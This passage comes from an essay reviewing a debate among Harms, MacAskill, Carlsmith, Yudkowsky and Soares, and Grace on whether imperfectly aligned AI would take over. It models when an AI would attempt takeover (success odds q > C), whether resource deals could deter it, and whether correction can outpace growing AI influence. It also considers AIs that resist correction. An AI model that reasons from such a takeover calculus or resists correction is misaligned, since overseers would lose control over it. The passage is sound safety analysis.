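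Harms used to think that any imperfectly aligned AI with a genuine opportunity to disempower humanity would cause a catastrophe. MacAskill's review persuaded him that an AI close enough to corrigible is probably an exception. Such an AI might accept corrections that bring it closer still, and it probably wouldn't disempower humanity even if it could, "at least, not in every instance it gets the opportunity". Harms thinks slow, careful work might make such an AI fully corrigible. He still believes that an attempt to build a corrigible AI has a significant chance of killing everyone.

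His qualification about "every instance" allows for the argument from many attempts. An AI that turns down 99.9% of its opportunities to seize power has a 63% chance of taking at least one in a thousand, if they are independent. An almost corrigible AI may therefore be good enough if it rarely has the chance to seize power, but not if it has the chance every day.

### Why an AI would take over at all

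Carlsmith also separates the question of how good the future would be after an AI took over from the question of whether the AI would have a reason to take over. Arguments from fragility tend to conflate the two.

Suppose an AI could take over easily, with certain success, and without breaking any of its rules. Then even an AI with exactly the right long-term values has a reason to take over, since it could use the power to improve the world. Carlsmith notes that a sovereign AI, as people usually imagine it, does take over. In this case, fragility explains why a takeover by an AI with slightly wrong values would turn out badly, but it isn't needed to explain the takeover itself.

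Fragility matters more to the AI's motives when takeover is risky. Let the AI value a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and a future under human control at $C$. If it cares only about the expected result, it will attempt a takeover when its chance of success $q$ satisfies

$$q > C$$

An AI that values the human future at 0.99 needs better than 99% odds of success before it will try to take over. If it values that future at only 0.01, it will try when the odds are barely above 1%.

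If value is fragile in both directions, people and the AI each find the other's ideal future nearly worthless, so $C$ is close to 0. The almost-all reading would then make a takeover attempt more likely and a successful one more harmful. The attempt may not become more likely if many groups share control of the human future, or if nobody optimises that future very hard, because the AI might then like it better.

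The book gives a different reason why AIs would want to take over. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a huge mix of preferences probably has at least one that is open-ended, which it could always satisfy slightly better with more matter and energy. This applies the argument from many attempts to the preferences inside a single mind. If an AI had 100 preferences, each with an independent 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was open-ended would be over 99%.

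Carlsmith replies that an AI might care about just one thing, such as a strange version of reward, instead of having many preferences. Even if one of its preferences is open-ended, the others may outweigh it. If the AI gets 99% of what it wants under human control, and extra galaxies would add only the last 1%, then $C$ is 0.99 and it has little reason to gamble on takeover. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the AI would give up practically nothing to take over, which he considers a poor assumption for AIs of intermediate ability.

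MacAskill makes a similar point about an AI that values nothing except paperclips. Its ideal world would be worthless to us whether or not it is averse to risk, but a risk-averse AI might accept a guaranteed income from humans instead of trying to take over the world. Suppose humans offer it 1% of all resources. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount will refuse if its chance of taking over is above 1%. One that values them by their square root will refuse only if that chance is above 10%, because the square root of 0.01 is 0.1.

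Harms answers that cooperation may be risky too, because humans could shut the AI down or a rival AI could replace it. If the AI expects humans to keep the deal only half the time and otherwise leave it with nothing, those thresholds fall to 0.5% and 5%. Such a deal works only if the AI is fairly likely to fail at takeover and fairly confident that humans will keep their word.

### Correction against growing influence

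Katja Grace considers the possibility that AIs gain influence over years rather than taking over suddenly, while people keep changing them, limiting their roles and building new AIs. She thinks the outcome would depend on whether people correct the AIs' values faster than the AIs gain influence. The world already contains many agents with somewhat wrong aims, including companies and political movements, and laws and social pressure keep most of them in check. It isn't obvious to her that slightly misaligned AIs would be worse than these.

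Suppose AIs start with 1% of all influence and their share keeps doubling until they control everything. Meanwhile, people steadily reduce an initial error of 20% in the AIs' values:

| Time to halve the error, compared with the time for influence to double | Error left when AIs control everything |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.2% |
| Twice as long | 2% |
| Ten times as long | 13% |

How much the remaining error matters still depends on which reading of fragility is right. If small errors are mostly mild, an error of 0.2% is close to perfect. If almost all errors are ruinous, however small, correction only delays the disaster unless people also stop AIs from optimising without limit. Grace thinks the AIs might by then be aligned well enough to create a future we would recognise as a wonderful utopia, though not the best one possible.

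She presents these speeds as something to measure and says she has seen little analysis of them. Bensinger is pessimistic about them because companies tend to wait for a mishap, find an easy patch and carry on, which works only as long as the mishaps are small. Correction also depends on the AIs allowing it. If they learn to resist it, their influence keeps growing after the error has stopped shrinking.
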